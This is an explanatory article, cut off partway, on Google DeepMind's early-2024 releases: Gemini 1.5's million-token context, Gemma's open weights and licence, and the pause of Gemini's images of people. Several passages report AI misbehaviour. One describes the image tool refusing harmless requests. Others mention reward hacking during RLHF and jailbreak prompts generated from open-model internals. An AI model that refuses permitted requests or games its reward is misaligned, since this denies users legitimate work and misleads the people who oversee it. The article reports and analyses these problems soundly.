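# Google DeepMind, January to March 2024: Gemini 1.5, Gemma and the Gemini image backlash

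## Google DeepMind in early 2024 and the release of Gemini 1.5

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, an independent company founded in 2010 that Google bought in 2014, with the Brain team of Google Research. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the combined laboratory. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told employees that the work called for greater speed and simpler decision-making. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest effort to avoid falling behind.

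The new laboratory's first big release was Gemini, a family of large language models. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The learned numbers that make up a model are its weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that Google had trained it from the start on several kinds of material, including images and sound. Google's chatbot, Bard, began using a fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro the same day. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour. Google held Ultra back for safety checks that included red-teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause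 harm.

On 8 February 2024 Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, announced that the chatbot would take the models' name and that subscribers to a $19.99-a-month plan could use Ultra. Since then "Gemini" has meant both the models and the app. The main events of the quarter were these:

- About 1 February: Google adds image generation to Bard.
- 8 February: Bard becomes Gemini, with a mobile app and a paid tier.
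- 15 February: Google announces Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of up to one million tokens.
- 21 February: Google releases the first Gemma models as open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download, under a licence that may still restrict their use. In the same week news emerges of Google DeepMind's new AI Safety and Alignment organisation.
- 22 February: Google pauses the Gemini app's images of people.
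- March: Google DeepMind researchers publish a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm.

### One million tokens

Pichai and Hassabis presented Gemini 1.5 in *Our next-generation model*, a week after the renaming. They said the first version, a mid-size model called 1.5 Pro, was about as good as 1.0 Ultra but used less computing. The developer Simon Willison wrote the same day, in a piece also titled *Our next-generation model* (Willison, 2024), that the big news was context length.

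A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or pieces of an image, sound or video. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Everything the user supplies has to fit inside it, including attached files and the earlier turns of a conversation. When a chatbot loses track of something from the start of a long conversation, a common reason is that the early tokens no longer fit in the window.

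Gemini, like most language models, is a transformer, which works roughly as follows. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares the token with the others in the context window, scores them for relevance and mixes in information from those with high scores. A second set of calculations then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

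Gemini 1.0 had a context window of 32,000 tokens, according to Google's own posts, though SiliconANGLE reported 13,000 for the earlier Gemini Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro was to have a standard window of 128,000 tokens, and a limited group of developers and business customers could try up to 1 million in a private preview. Google's researchers had run the model on 10 million. According to Google (2024), the largest window in any publicly available model had until then been 200,000 tokens. A million tokens can hold about 700,000 words (seven novels, by Willison's estimate), an hour of video or 11 hours of audio.

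The comparison step in attention makes long windows expensive. If the model compares every token with every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the length:

| Tokens in the window | Text, relative to Gemini 1.0 | Token pairs | Pairs, relative to Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1 | about 1 billion | 1 |
| 128,000 | 4 | about 16 billion | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | about 31 | 1 trillion | about 977 |
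| 10,000,000 | about 313 | 100 trillion | about 97,700 |

A million-token prompt is 31.25 times as long as a 32,000-token one, so it has about 977 times as many pairs of tokens (31.25 × 31.25). Language models usually compare a token only with the ones before it, which roughly halves every count but doesn't change the ratios. The second block of calculations in each layer grows only in proportion to the text's length. Without any shortcut, a full million-token prompt would need between 31 and 977 times as much computing as a full 32,000-token one, and comparing pairs would take up a larger share of that computing as the text got longer.

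*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, lists the published shortcuts for handling long text. Some reorganise the attention calculation so that it needs far less memory. Others skip some of the comparisons, carry forward a condensed record of earlier text, or fetch only the passages that look relevant. Google did not disclose which of these it used, if any. Pichai and Hassabis credited the longer window to "a series of machine learning innovations" without elaborating.

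*What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), a set of interviews that Google published the next day, comes closest to an account of the work. The original goal was 128,000 tokens, but Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, proposed 1 million as an ambitious target. Denis Teplyashin, an engineer, recalled a series of breakthroughs that took the window from 128,000 tokens to 512,000, then 1 million, then 10 million. Savinov added that 10 million was already close to the thermal limit of Google's own AI chips. These recollections don't identify a method, but Savinov's remark suggests that hardware still limited the window's length after the breakthroughs.

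### Mixture of experts

Google did name one design change: Gemini 1.5 is a mixture of experts, a network in which each input passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. In published designs, several of them from Google, the experts usually replace the second block of calculations in a layer, which processes each token separately. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or two with the highest scores. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router. Training adjusts the routers and experts together without anyone assigning subjects to the experts, and the resulting division of labour need not match any human category.

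This design lets a model store a great deal while using only a fraction of it at each step. Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model that Hsieh and colleagues also tested, has 141 billion weights but uses 39 billion for each token. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024) reports that Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, gave the same reason at the press briefing for Gemini 1.5. He said that larger models are more capable but expensive to train and run, so it helps if only a few parts activate.

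This reduces the computation needed for each token. In the usual design it does not reduce the number of token pairs, because attention is unchanged. Mixture of experts can therefore explain how a mid-size model came close to Ultra with less computation, but it does not by itself explain a context window of a million tokens.

Google did not disclose in its launch posts how many experts the model had, how many weights it had in total or used per token, or how the team trained it to use long inputs. The company had disclosed equally little about the larger Gemini 1.0 models, as The Decoder noted in December 2023. Outsiders therefore could not tell how far Google had reduced the computation needed for long inputs or was simply supplying more of it. The terms of the preview suggest that it was supplying more. Google warned testers to expect delays and planned to charge more for larger context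 windows. In one demonstration, the model took about a minute to answer a question about a 44-minute film.

### What Google tested before the release

Pichai and Hassabis reported that 1.5 Pro beat 1.0 Pro on 87% of the benchmarks Google used in developing its language models, and performed at a broadly similar level to 1.0 Ultra. The 87% figure doesn't measure how large the improvements were, and Google chose the benchmarks itself.

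The more interesting test was translation from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and a single grammar manual. Google's researchers put the manual and some example sentences into the prompt. Pichai and Hassabis judged that the model translated at a similar level to a person who had learned from the same material. They called this in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up a new skill from the prompt without fine-tuning or any other change to its weights. Machel Reid, a research scientist on the project, told Gartenberg that the model could not manage the translation without the book, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that it had already learned Kalamang in training. A decent translation also has to combine rules and vocabulary from different parts of the manual. However, the test covered only one language and one kind of task, and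 a learner's level is a modest standard.

Google relied on a needle-in-a-haystack test to evaluate the long context window itself. The tester hides a short passage containing a particular fact in a long block of text, then asks the model for that fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the passage 99% of the time in blocks of up to 1 million tokens.

Safety testing was less complete. Pichai and Hassabis said Google had taken the same approach as with Gemini 1.0, with extensive evaluations for content safety and for representational harms, meaning demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of groups of people. They added that Google was still developing further tests for the new long-context abilities. The preview opened to outside developers that same day, before Google had finished the safety tests for the model's distinguishing feature.

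How serious this gap was depends on what one thinks a long context window adds. In-context learning works with any kind of content, so a prompt long enough to teach a language can also hold a technical manual that was not in the model's training data, or a very large number of examples of the model misbehaving. Tests with short prompts would not show how the model responds to such material. However, access was limited, and Google controlled the servers and could withdraw the feature at any time, which it could not do with downloaded weights. Google DeepMind later ran dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.5. Later in 2024 it also introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy linking levels of dangerous capability to safeguards, which Google has since revised.

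### Finding a fact and using a text

The 99% result is impressive as retrieval, but it does not show whether a model can reason over the whole text. Suppose the hidden sentence gives "the special magic number for long-context" as 12345, a form that Hsieh and colleagues use, and the question asks for the number in the same words. The model only has to find those words in the text and copy what follows. It could ignore the remaining 700,000 words and still score full marks. Questions such as whether a contract contradicts itself, or why a character in a novel changes sides, require many passages at once, and the person asking often cannot say beforehand which ones.

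*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on statements that readers wrote about novels, makes the complaint more specific. A needle contains only as much evidence as fits in a short passage, and it stands out because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. The task is also artificial, so it is a poor guide to real work.

Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER to be as convenient as the needle test but more demanding. It has 13 tasks in four groups. The retrieval tasks use several needles, some of them decoys. In the tracing task, one line of the text gives the variable X1 a value, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, and so on, and the model must list every variable with that value. The aggregation tasks ask for the most common words in a long list, and the question-answering tasks hide the paragraph that contains the answer among irrelevant ones. The researchers tested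 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples for each task and length. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens.

Average scores for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Advertised window | At 4,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
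| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 |

Nearly all of these models scored almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but only about half of the 17 stayed above the pass mark at 32,000 tokens. LWM, which had the same advertised limit of a million tokens as Gemini, missed the mark even at 4,000. The advertised limit therefore indicates very little beyond how much input a model will accept.

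Gemini 1.5 Pro did best by a wide margin, losing 2.3 points where GPT-4 lost 15.4, and this supports Google's claim. But the test stopped at 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the window Google advertised, and Hsieh and colleagues suggested a harder version specifically for this model. They also acknowledged that they could not check their artificial tasks against realistic ones.

A year later, *NoLiMa* (2025) used questions that share as few words as possible with the needle, whereas the usual needle test, and most of RULER, had kept that overlap. The model has to connect the two using general knowledge. In an invented example, the text mentions in passing that Clara's flat looks out on the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in France. All 12 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 92.6% on short texts and 48.2%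 at 32,000 tokens.

That is a loss of nearly half at about 3% of the advertised million tokens, even though the model's RULER score barely fell over the same range. The questions themselves were not too hard, since the model answered most of them when the text was short. The most likely explanation is that much of its steadiness over long inputs depended on matching words, and that it had far more trouble finding a relevant passage that shared few words with the question. The two papers may have tested different versions of 1.5 Pro, which Google updated in May 2024, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Finding the passage may not be the only difficulty. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse on longer inputs even when they retrieve everything they need.

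### Long context since then

Google widened access quickly. By 14 May 2024, it offered the million-token window as a preview in more than 200 countries and territories, along with 1.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model with the same window (Velloso and Woodward, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*). Developers could join a waiting list for a 2-million-token window. Google also promised context caching for June, which would let developers send a large file once and then ask repeated questions about it.

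After that the maximum context window stopped growing. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a mixture-of-experts model with a window of up to 1 million tokens, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists the same window for a July 2026 model. According to AI Toolbox (2026), a guide to model limits, the Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026 have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output. A window that was experimental and limited to selected testers in February 2024 had become standard, and Google seems to have put its effort elsewhere.

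The context window in the app can be much smaller. AI Toolbox puts the limit at 32,000 tokens for users without a paid plan, the same as Gemini 1.0 in 2023, and at 1 million only for the two most expensive plans. Even some subscribers to those plans doubt that they receive the full amount. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported complaints that Gemini lost track of chats far short of the advertised length. The complaints came from a handful of users and are weak evidence about the model, since an app may send it only part of a conversation.

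Google Cloud's developer guide, *Long context*, still leads with retrieval, at above 99%, rather than with reasoning over long texts. Researchers are still working on the problem that NoLiMa exposed, at least in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On a question-answering task over the same lengths, its score falls only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model tracks positions in the text, raises the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but they still fall as the text gets longer. A model of that size is a poor proxy for Gemini 4, which may well do far better.

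## Gemma: Google DeepMind's first Gemma open weights

Six days after announcing Gemini 1.5, Google released two much smaller language models that anyone could download and run. In its announcement, *Gemma*, Google said they shared research and technology with Gemini but could run on a laptop. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B each came as a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. All four handled only text, mostly English, and had a context window of 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of what Google had just shown with Gemini 1.5.

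In *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, Kahn (2024) called the release a change of course for a company that had sided firmly with proprietary models. This slightly overstates the change, since Google had already given away language models such as BERT and T5. The motive was partly commercial. Tris Warkentin, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that developers often combined cheap open models with expensive proprietary ones. Google hoped to bring whole projects onto its cloud service by offering both.

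### Size and training

The technical report, also called *Gemma*, by Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024), gives the exact number of weights in each model:

| Model | Embedding weights | Other weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 524,550,144 | 1,981,884,416 | 2,506,434,560 |
| Gemma 7B | 786,825,216 | 7,751,248,896 | 8,538,074,112 |

Gemma 7B has about 8.5 billion weights, 22% more than the 7 billion in its name. Its embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, is unusually large for an English model because Gemma took its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens from Gemini, which had to handle many languages. Even without the table, the number of weights would round up to 8 billion. Some of Gemma's lead over other "7B" models may come from its size.

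Google trained the 2B model on 3 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 6 trillion, mainly web pages, mathematics and code. Before training, the team used software to remove some personal information, harmful or low-quality text, and the questions from the tests it planned to use later. Towards the end of training, the team raised the share of high-quality material.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, turned the base model into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good responses, some written by people and some by other models. To choose the mix of examples, the team had a larger model compare Gemma's answers with those of a baseline model, without labels showing which model had written each answer.

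The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score *r*. It relied on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

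Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Once the reward model fitted the human choices reasonably well, the team used an algorithm to adjust Gemma's weights so that its answers scored higher. Mesnard and colleagues call this algorithm novel but don't describe it. The usual danger at this stage is reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. To guard against it, the team again used a larger model as an independent judge.

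### Results against Mistral and Llama

The main rivals were Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 2. These are some of the base models' scores, in per cent:

| Test | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 64.3 | 62.5 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.4 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 24.3 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
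| HumanEval (programming) | 32.3 | 26.2 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.4 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| Average of 18 tests | 56.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 52.2 |

Mesnard and colleagues say that Gemma beat similarly sized open models on 11 of the 18 tests, but their figures show ten wins and a tie. The lead in mathematics held up when the model-sharing company Hugging Face ran its own tests, with Gemma 7B still 13 points ahead of Mistral on GSM8K. On MMLU, its lead shrank from 1.8 points to 0.4 in the same tests. The Llama 2 scores are Meta's published ones, because Meta's licence kept Google from running the model.

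Google updated the instruction-tuned models soon afterwards, releasing Gemma 1.1 on 5 April 2024, according to TechTarget. The April edition of the technical report puts the new models' results first and the February ones in an appendix. On about 1,000 prompts that tested how well a model follows instructions, human judges preferred the February 7B model to Mistral's 51.7% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The confidence interval was 49.6% to 53.8%, so the two may have been equally good. With Gemma 1.1 7B, the win rate rose to 61.2%. On about 400 safety prompts, it rose from 58% to 63.5%.

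The automated safety tests were more mixed. These are seven of the ten in the report, for the instruction-tuned models. Higher is better except in the first row:

| Test | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Gemma 1.0 7B (February) | Gemma 1.1 7B (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity (offensive text) | 8.44 | 7.90 | 8.04 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (stereotypes) | 97.53 | 92.54 | 86.06 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 84.45 | 71.99 | 85.08 |
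| Winogender (gender and jobs) | 64.3 | 54.17 | 57.64 |
| WinoBias type 1 (gender and jobs) | 65.72 | 59.09 | 59.22 |
| WinoBias type 2 | 84.53 | 92.23 | 89.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.54 | 44.84 | 45.34 |

Mesnard and colleagues say their models outperformed competitors on six standard safety benchmarks, but the February model trailed Mistral on five of these seven measures. The update, Gemma 1.1, gained 13 points on the disambiguated version of BBQ, where the text contains the answer. It lost 6 points on the ambiguous version, where the text doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is to say so, perhaps because it had become more likely to commit to an answer.

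The team also tested how much training text the base models could reproduce. This matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because Google cannot filter the output or repair the copies people already have. The researchers took 10,000 documents from each body of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and counted a document as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Allowing small differences raised the count by about half. Overall, Gemma memorised text at about the same rate as PaLM, an earlier Google model. An automated scanner, which often raises false alarms, flagged personal data in some of the memorised text, but none in its most sensitive category. Even with no such cases among 10,000 documents, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would be many documents across trillions of tokens of training text.

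### The case for releasing the weights

Mesnard and colleagues argued that openness speeds up science and lets small companies and independent developers build things they otherwise could not. They accepted that it also gives tools to people who want to cause harm, but judged that Gemma would have a "negligible" effect on overall risk because larger systems were already accessible. They concluded that the models' usefulness for research, auditing and new products outweighed the risks.

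This argument is based only on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do. A model that could help someone write convincing disinformation adds little risk if that person can already download a better one.

*Gemma: Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology* concedes that Google can never take the weights back, that it cannot prevent people from fine-tuning them for malicious purposes, and that there was no established framework for evaluating open models. These concessions weaken its argument less than one might expect. If a stronger open model is already in circulation, recalling Gemma would not stop an attacker, who could fine-tune the stronger model instead. Comparing the two models also does not require measuring exactly how dangerous Gemma is.

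The argument depends on which larger systems are meant. Gemini Ultra is a poor comparison because Google can filter requests to it and cut off abusers. The right comparison is with other downloadable models, and here the argument mostly holds, since Meta had released a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in 2023. Still, the argument is in tension with the claims about Gemma's performance. Gemma 7B nearly doubled Mistral 7B's score on competition maths and beat Llama 2 13B on average, so it did add something for people who wanted a capable model on an ordinary computer.

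The missing evaluation framework is a bigger problem for outsiders trying to check the judgement. Bias and toxicity benchmarks measure how the instruction-tuned model behaves by default. They are little help in predicting what a determined attacker could turn it into, especially as Google also released the base models, which had no safety fine-tuning to remove. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and autonomous replication among the areas tested, and says that Gemma had to meet a higher standard than Google's proprietary models. The model card, Google's *Model Page* (2024), reports only that the results were within acceptable thresholds under internal policies, without giving the thresholds or the scores for these dangers.

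Kahn raised the possibility that Gemma's similarity to Gemini could make it easier to get past Gemini's safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the internals of an open model to generate prompts that also got past the safeguards of most proprietary models. Kahn did not report an actual attack of this kind on Gemini. The availability of larger models does not remove this risk, because only Google's own open model could create it.

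"Negligible" was probably a fair estimate for two small text models in February 2024. The reasoning becomes less reassuring each time it is reused, because every developer can point to the previous developer's release, and many small additions can amount to a large one. Mesnard and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, writing that more capable models might call for longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access.

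### The licence

Google called Gemma an "open model" rather than open source because its terms restricted what people could use it for. An open-source licence lets people use, change and redistribute a program for any purpose. Google also did not release Gemma's training data, which it described only in general terms, so outsiders could alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

Google's terms let organisations of any size use Gemma commercially, whereas Meta's licence for Llama 2 shut out its largest competitors. But anyone who passed on Gemma, or a model derived from it, had to bind the recipients to the same restrictions on use. The 1 April version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024) defined derived models to include separate models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. If a user broke the agreement, Google could end it, and the user then had to delete every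 copy. Google also reserved the right to restrict use remotely, though it had no obvious way to do that to a copy on someone's own computer.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) banned, among other things, malware, scams, incitement to violence, undisclosed impersonation, pornography, and automated decisions affecting people's rights in areas such as housing and employment. Such a policy gives companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect a reason to comply, but it is unlikely to deter anonymous criminals. The policy also forbade attempts to bypass safety filters or deliberately make Gemma break the rules. Read literally, this clause covered red-teaming, and it had no exception for research, although safety research was one of Google's main reasons for the release. But the clause appeared under the heading of dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, so a researcher could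 argue that it did not apply to well-meant tests.

The first complaint, which Willison made in *Gemma* on release, was about a different clause, which required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version". The clause made Gemma less appealing because one reason to run a model oneself is that nobody else can change it and break prompts that took a long time to get right. Willison soon added that the licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion and the BigScience language models had similar wording. By 1 April Google had dropped the requirement, leaving only a statement that it might update Gemma from time to time.

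### Research on Gemma

The promised benefit to research is easiest to see in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it and generally requires access to the weights. In April 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.) used Gemma 7B to test a better way of finding concepts inside a model.

Between its layers, Gemma 7B represents each token as 3,072 numbers, and a single number may respond to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers, and that only a few of these patterns are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find them. It approximates the model's list of numbers, x, as a sum:

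x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x₀ is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction and each f is its strength. Most of the strengths should be zero, so training penalises their total as well as errors in the sum. The penalty on the total also makes the remaining strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose there is only one direction, its true strength is 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the autoencoder's estimate is half the true strength.

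Rajamanoharan and colleagues used one part of the network to decide which directions are active and another to estimate how strong they are. The penalty on strengths applies only to the first part. On the models they tested, including Gemma 7B, the new method needed about half as many active directions for a similarly accurate reconstruction. They gave the old method 50% more directions because the new method takes more compute to train. In a small blind study, people found the directions from both methods about equally easy to interpret.

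Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, call this the first public work they know of to rigorously evaluate sparse autoencoders on a language model with over a billion weights. The work is only modest evidence for the benefits of releasing Gemma, because the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and could have studied the model anyway. The release did let others check and extend their work.

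Gemma Scope is better evidence. It is a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained for every layer of two next-generation models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training so many is expensive, and outsiders could not use them without the models' weights. Shah and colleagues thought Gemma 2 was small enough for academics to work with and large enough to behave in interesting ways. Google DeepMind also published the results of dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 2, which it had not done in the original model card.

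### Gemma in 2026

Gemma had over a billion downloads and more than 100,000 modified versions by August 2026, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that Google did not break the total down by model or year, and that the Chinese company Alibaba had just claimed 3 billion for its Qwen models. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, since one developer may download the same model many times.

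Google released the current generation, Gemma 4, in April 2026 and added a 12B model in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models of up to 31 billion weights that also accept images and, in some sizes, sound. In June the largest ranked 43rd on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Several of the open models above it had more than 20 times as many weights. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a specialised version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

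Gemma 4 is also the first generation with a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which does not include the prohibited-use policy. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the change was meant to give developers clarity and spare them "prescriptive terms of service". Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, welcomed the end of the "janky" old terms and noted that Qwen 3.5 had the same licence, so competition may have played a part. Google removed its restrictions on use as the models became far more capable, which suggests that it had never relied on them much for safety. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* still weighs the benefits of openness against the risk of malicious use. It says that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, though in 2024 Google had said that open models needed a higher standard. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), the old restrictions still apply to earlier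 models.

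## The Gemini app's images of people and why Google paused them

On 22 February 2024, the day after releasing Gemma, Google stopped its Gemini app from making pictures of people. The app had been drawing historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and it often refused requests to draw white people. Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier and did not bring back images of people until late August.

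### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to the app at the start of February, when it was still called Bard. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns a written description into an image.

By 21 February, screenshots of strange images from Gemini were spreading on the social network X. NBC Boston reported that a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced a racially diverse group in period uniforms, and that a request for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" produced another diverse group, including a woman. Users got similar results for the US Founding Fathers, Vikings and popes, and when one asked for Google's founders, the app drew Asian men. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who called it "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini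 to acknowledge that white people exist".

Google admitted the same day that the feature was "missing the mark". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep showing a wide range of people for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical subjects needed more nuance. Google paused the app's generation of images of people the next morning.

### What the tuning was for

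Many of the large picture collections that image generators learn from contain mostly white people and show most doctors as men, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Thao Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a study in which DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, drew white men 97% of the time when given prompts such as "CEO" or "director".

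There was also a commercial reason to vary the people in the images. A chatbot usually has no information about its user, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them. GovInsider's *Discover new drugs in months, not years, with AI* reports that Hassabis made this point about Google's users in more than 200 countries and said the feature had been "applied too bluntly".

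Training on better-balanced pictures would be a more thorough remedy, but it is expensive. OpenAI had taken a cheaper route, adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' requests before DALL-E 2 received them. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* notes that ChatGPT did much the same with DALL-E 3. Google was trying to solve a real problem, and adjusting requests was already normal in the industry.

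### Google's explanation

The fullest official account is Prabhakar Raghavan's (2024) *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February. Raghavan, a senior vice president, said that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people, and to show a range of people when the user had not specified one, but that two things then went wrong.

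The first was that the tuning didn't account for requests where showing a range of people made no sense. Neither "football players" nor "a German soldier in 1943" mentions race, but the date and place in the second request rule out most of the variety that would suit the first. A system that varies people whenever the user leaves race unstated will treat the two requests alike.

The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly classed them as sensitive. He gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as one request that the app should follow. He did not explain what he meant by "over time". A model's weights don't change just because people use it, so he may have meant successive rounds of tuning.

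The two faults needed separate fixes. The app left white people out of historical pictures where they belonged, so it had to make better use of historical context. It also refused users who explicitly asked for pictures of white people, so it needed a looser rule about when to refuse. Together, the faults looked like a policy against white people. Raghavan said Google had never wanted the app to refuse to draw any group.

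### How the app reportedly rewrote requests

A more detailed account comes from the website Pirate Wires, where Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, relied on unnamed people close to the project. The article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes. By its account, a request for an auto mechanic went through these steps:

1. The user types "show me an auto mechanic". Gemini identifies this as a request for a picture and passes it to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests.
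2. The smaller model turns it into several descriptions, such as "an African American female auto mechanic holding a wrench" and an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls.
3. The image model checks these descriptions against safety rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people.
4. It draws the pictures, checks them against the same rules and returns them to the user.

The rewriting model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. A third language model generated the training examples, following several pages of diversity instructions. One source estimated that the team spent about half its engineering hours on this work.

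If the account is right, it explains the first fault well. The rewriting model would have turned the 1943 request into descriptions of German soldiers of various races, and Imagen 2 would have drawn them as described. Imagen 2 might have drawn a more typical soldier from the user's own words, but it would not have received them.

Google confirmed much less than this. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning" and did not mention a rewriting model. Platformer separately reported that Gemini rewrote prompts, and advertised a podcast interview in which Hassabis would discuss why. Phan saw strong hints of rewriting in the pictures but did not treat it as certain. The rewriting is therefore fairly well supported, but only Solana's sources support the three-model chain and their most damaging claim, that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch.

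### A test of the trade-off

Later in 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles measured how far instructions of this kind distort history (*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*). They could not test Gemini because of the pause, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.

The researchers assembled 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case paired a historical event with a group of participants and listed the races or genders actually present. A language model proposed the cases and labelled them from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers asked each image model for the participants' faces, first plainly and then with an added instruction either to show people "from diverse gender / racial groups" or to draw the scene as if anyone could have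 held the role, whatever their gender or skin colour. Software then classified the faces by seven racial groups and two genders.

One measure was the accuracy of the set of groups shown. Another was excess diversity:

excess diversity = (groups shown − groups really present) / groups possible

If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows three racial groups, the excess is (3 − 1) / 7, or about 29%. These are the results for DALL-E 3, in per cent, averaged over the two additions:

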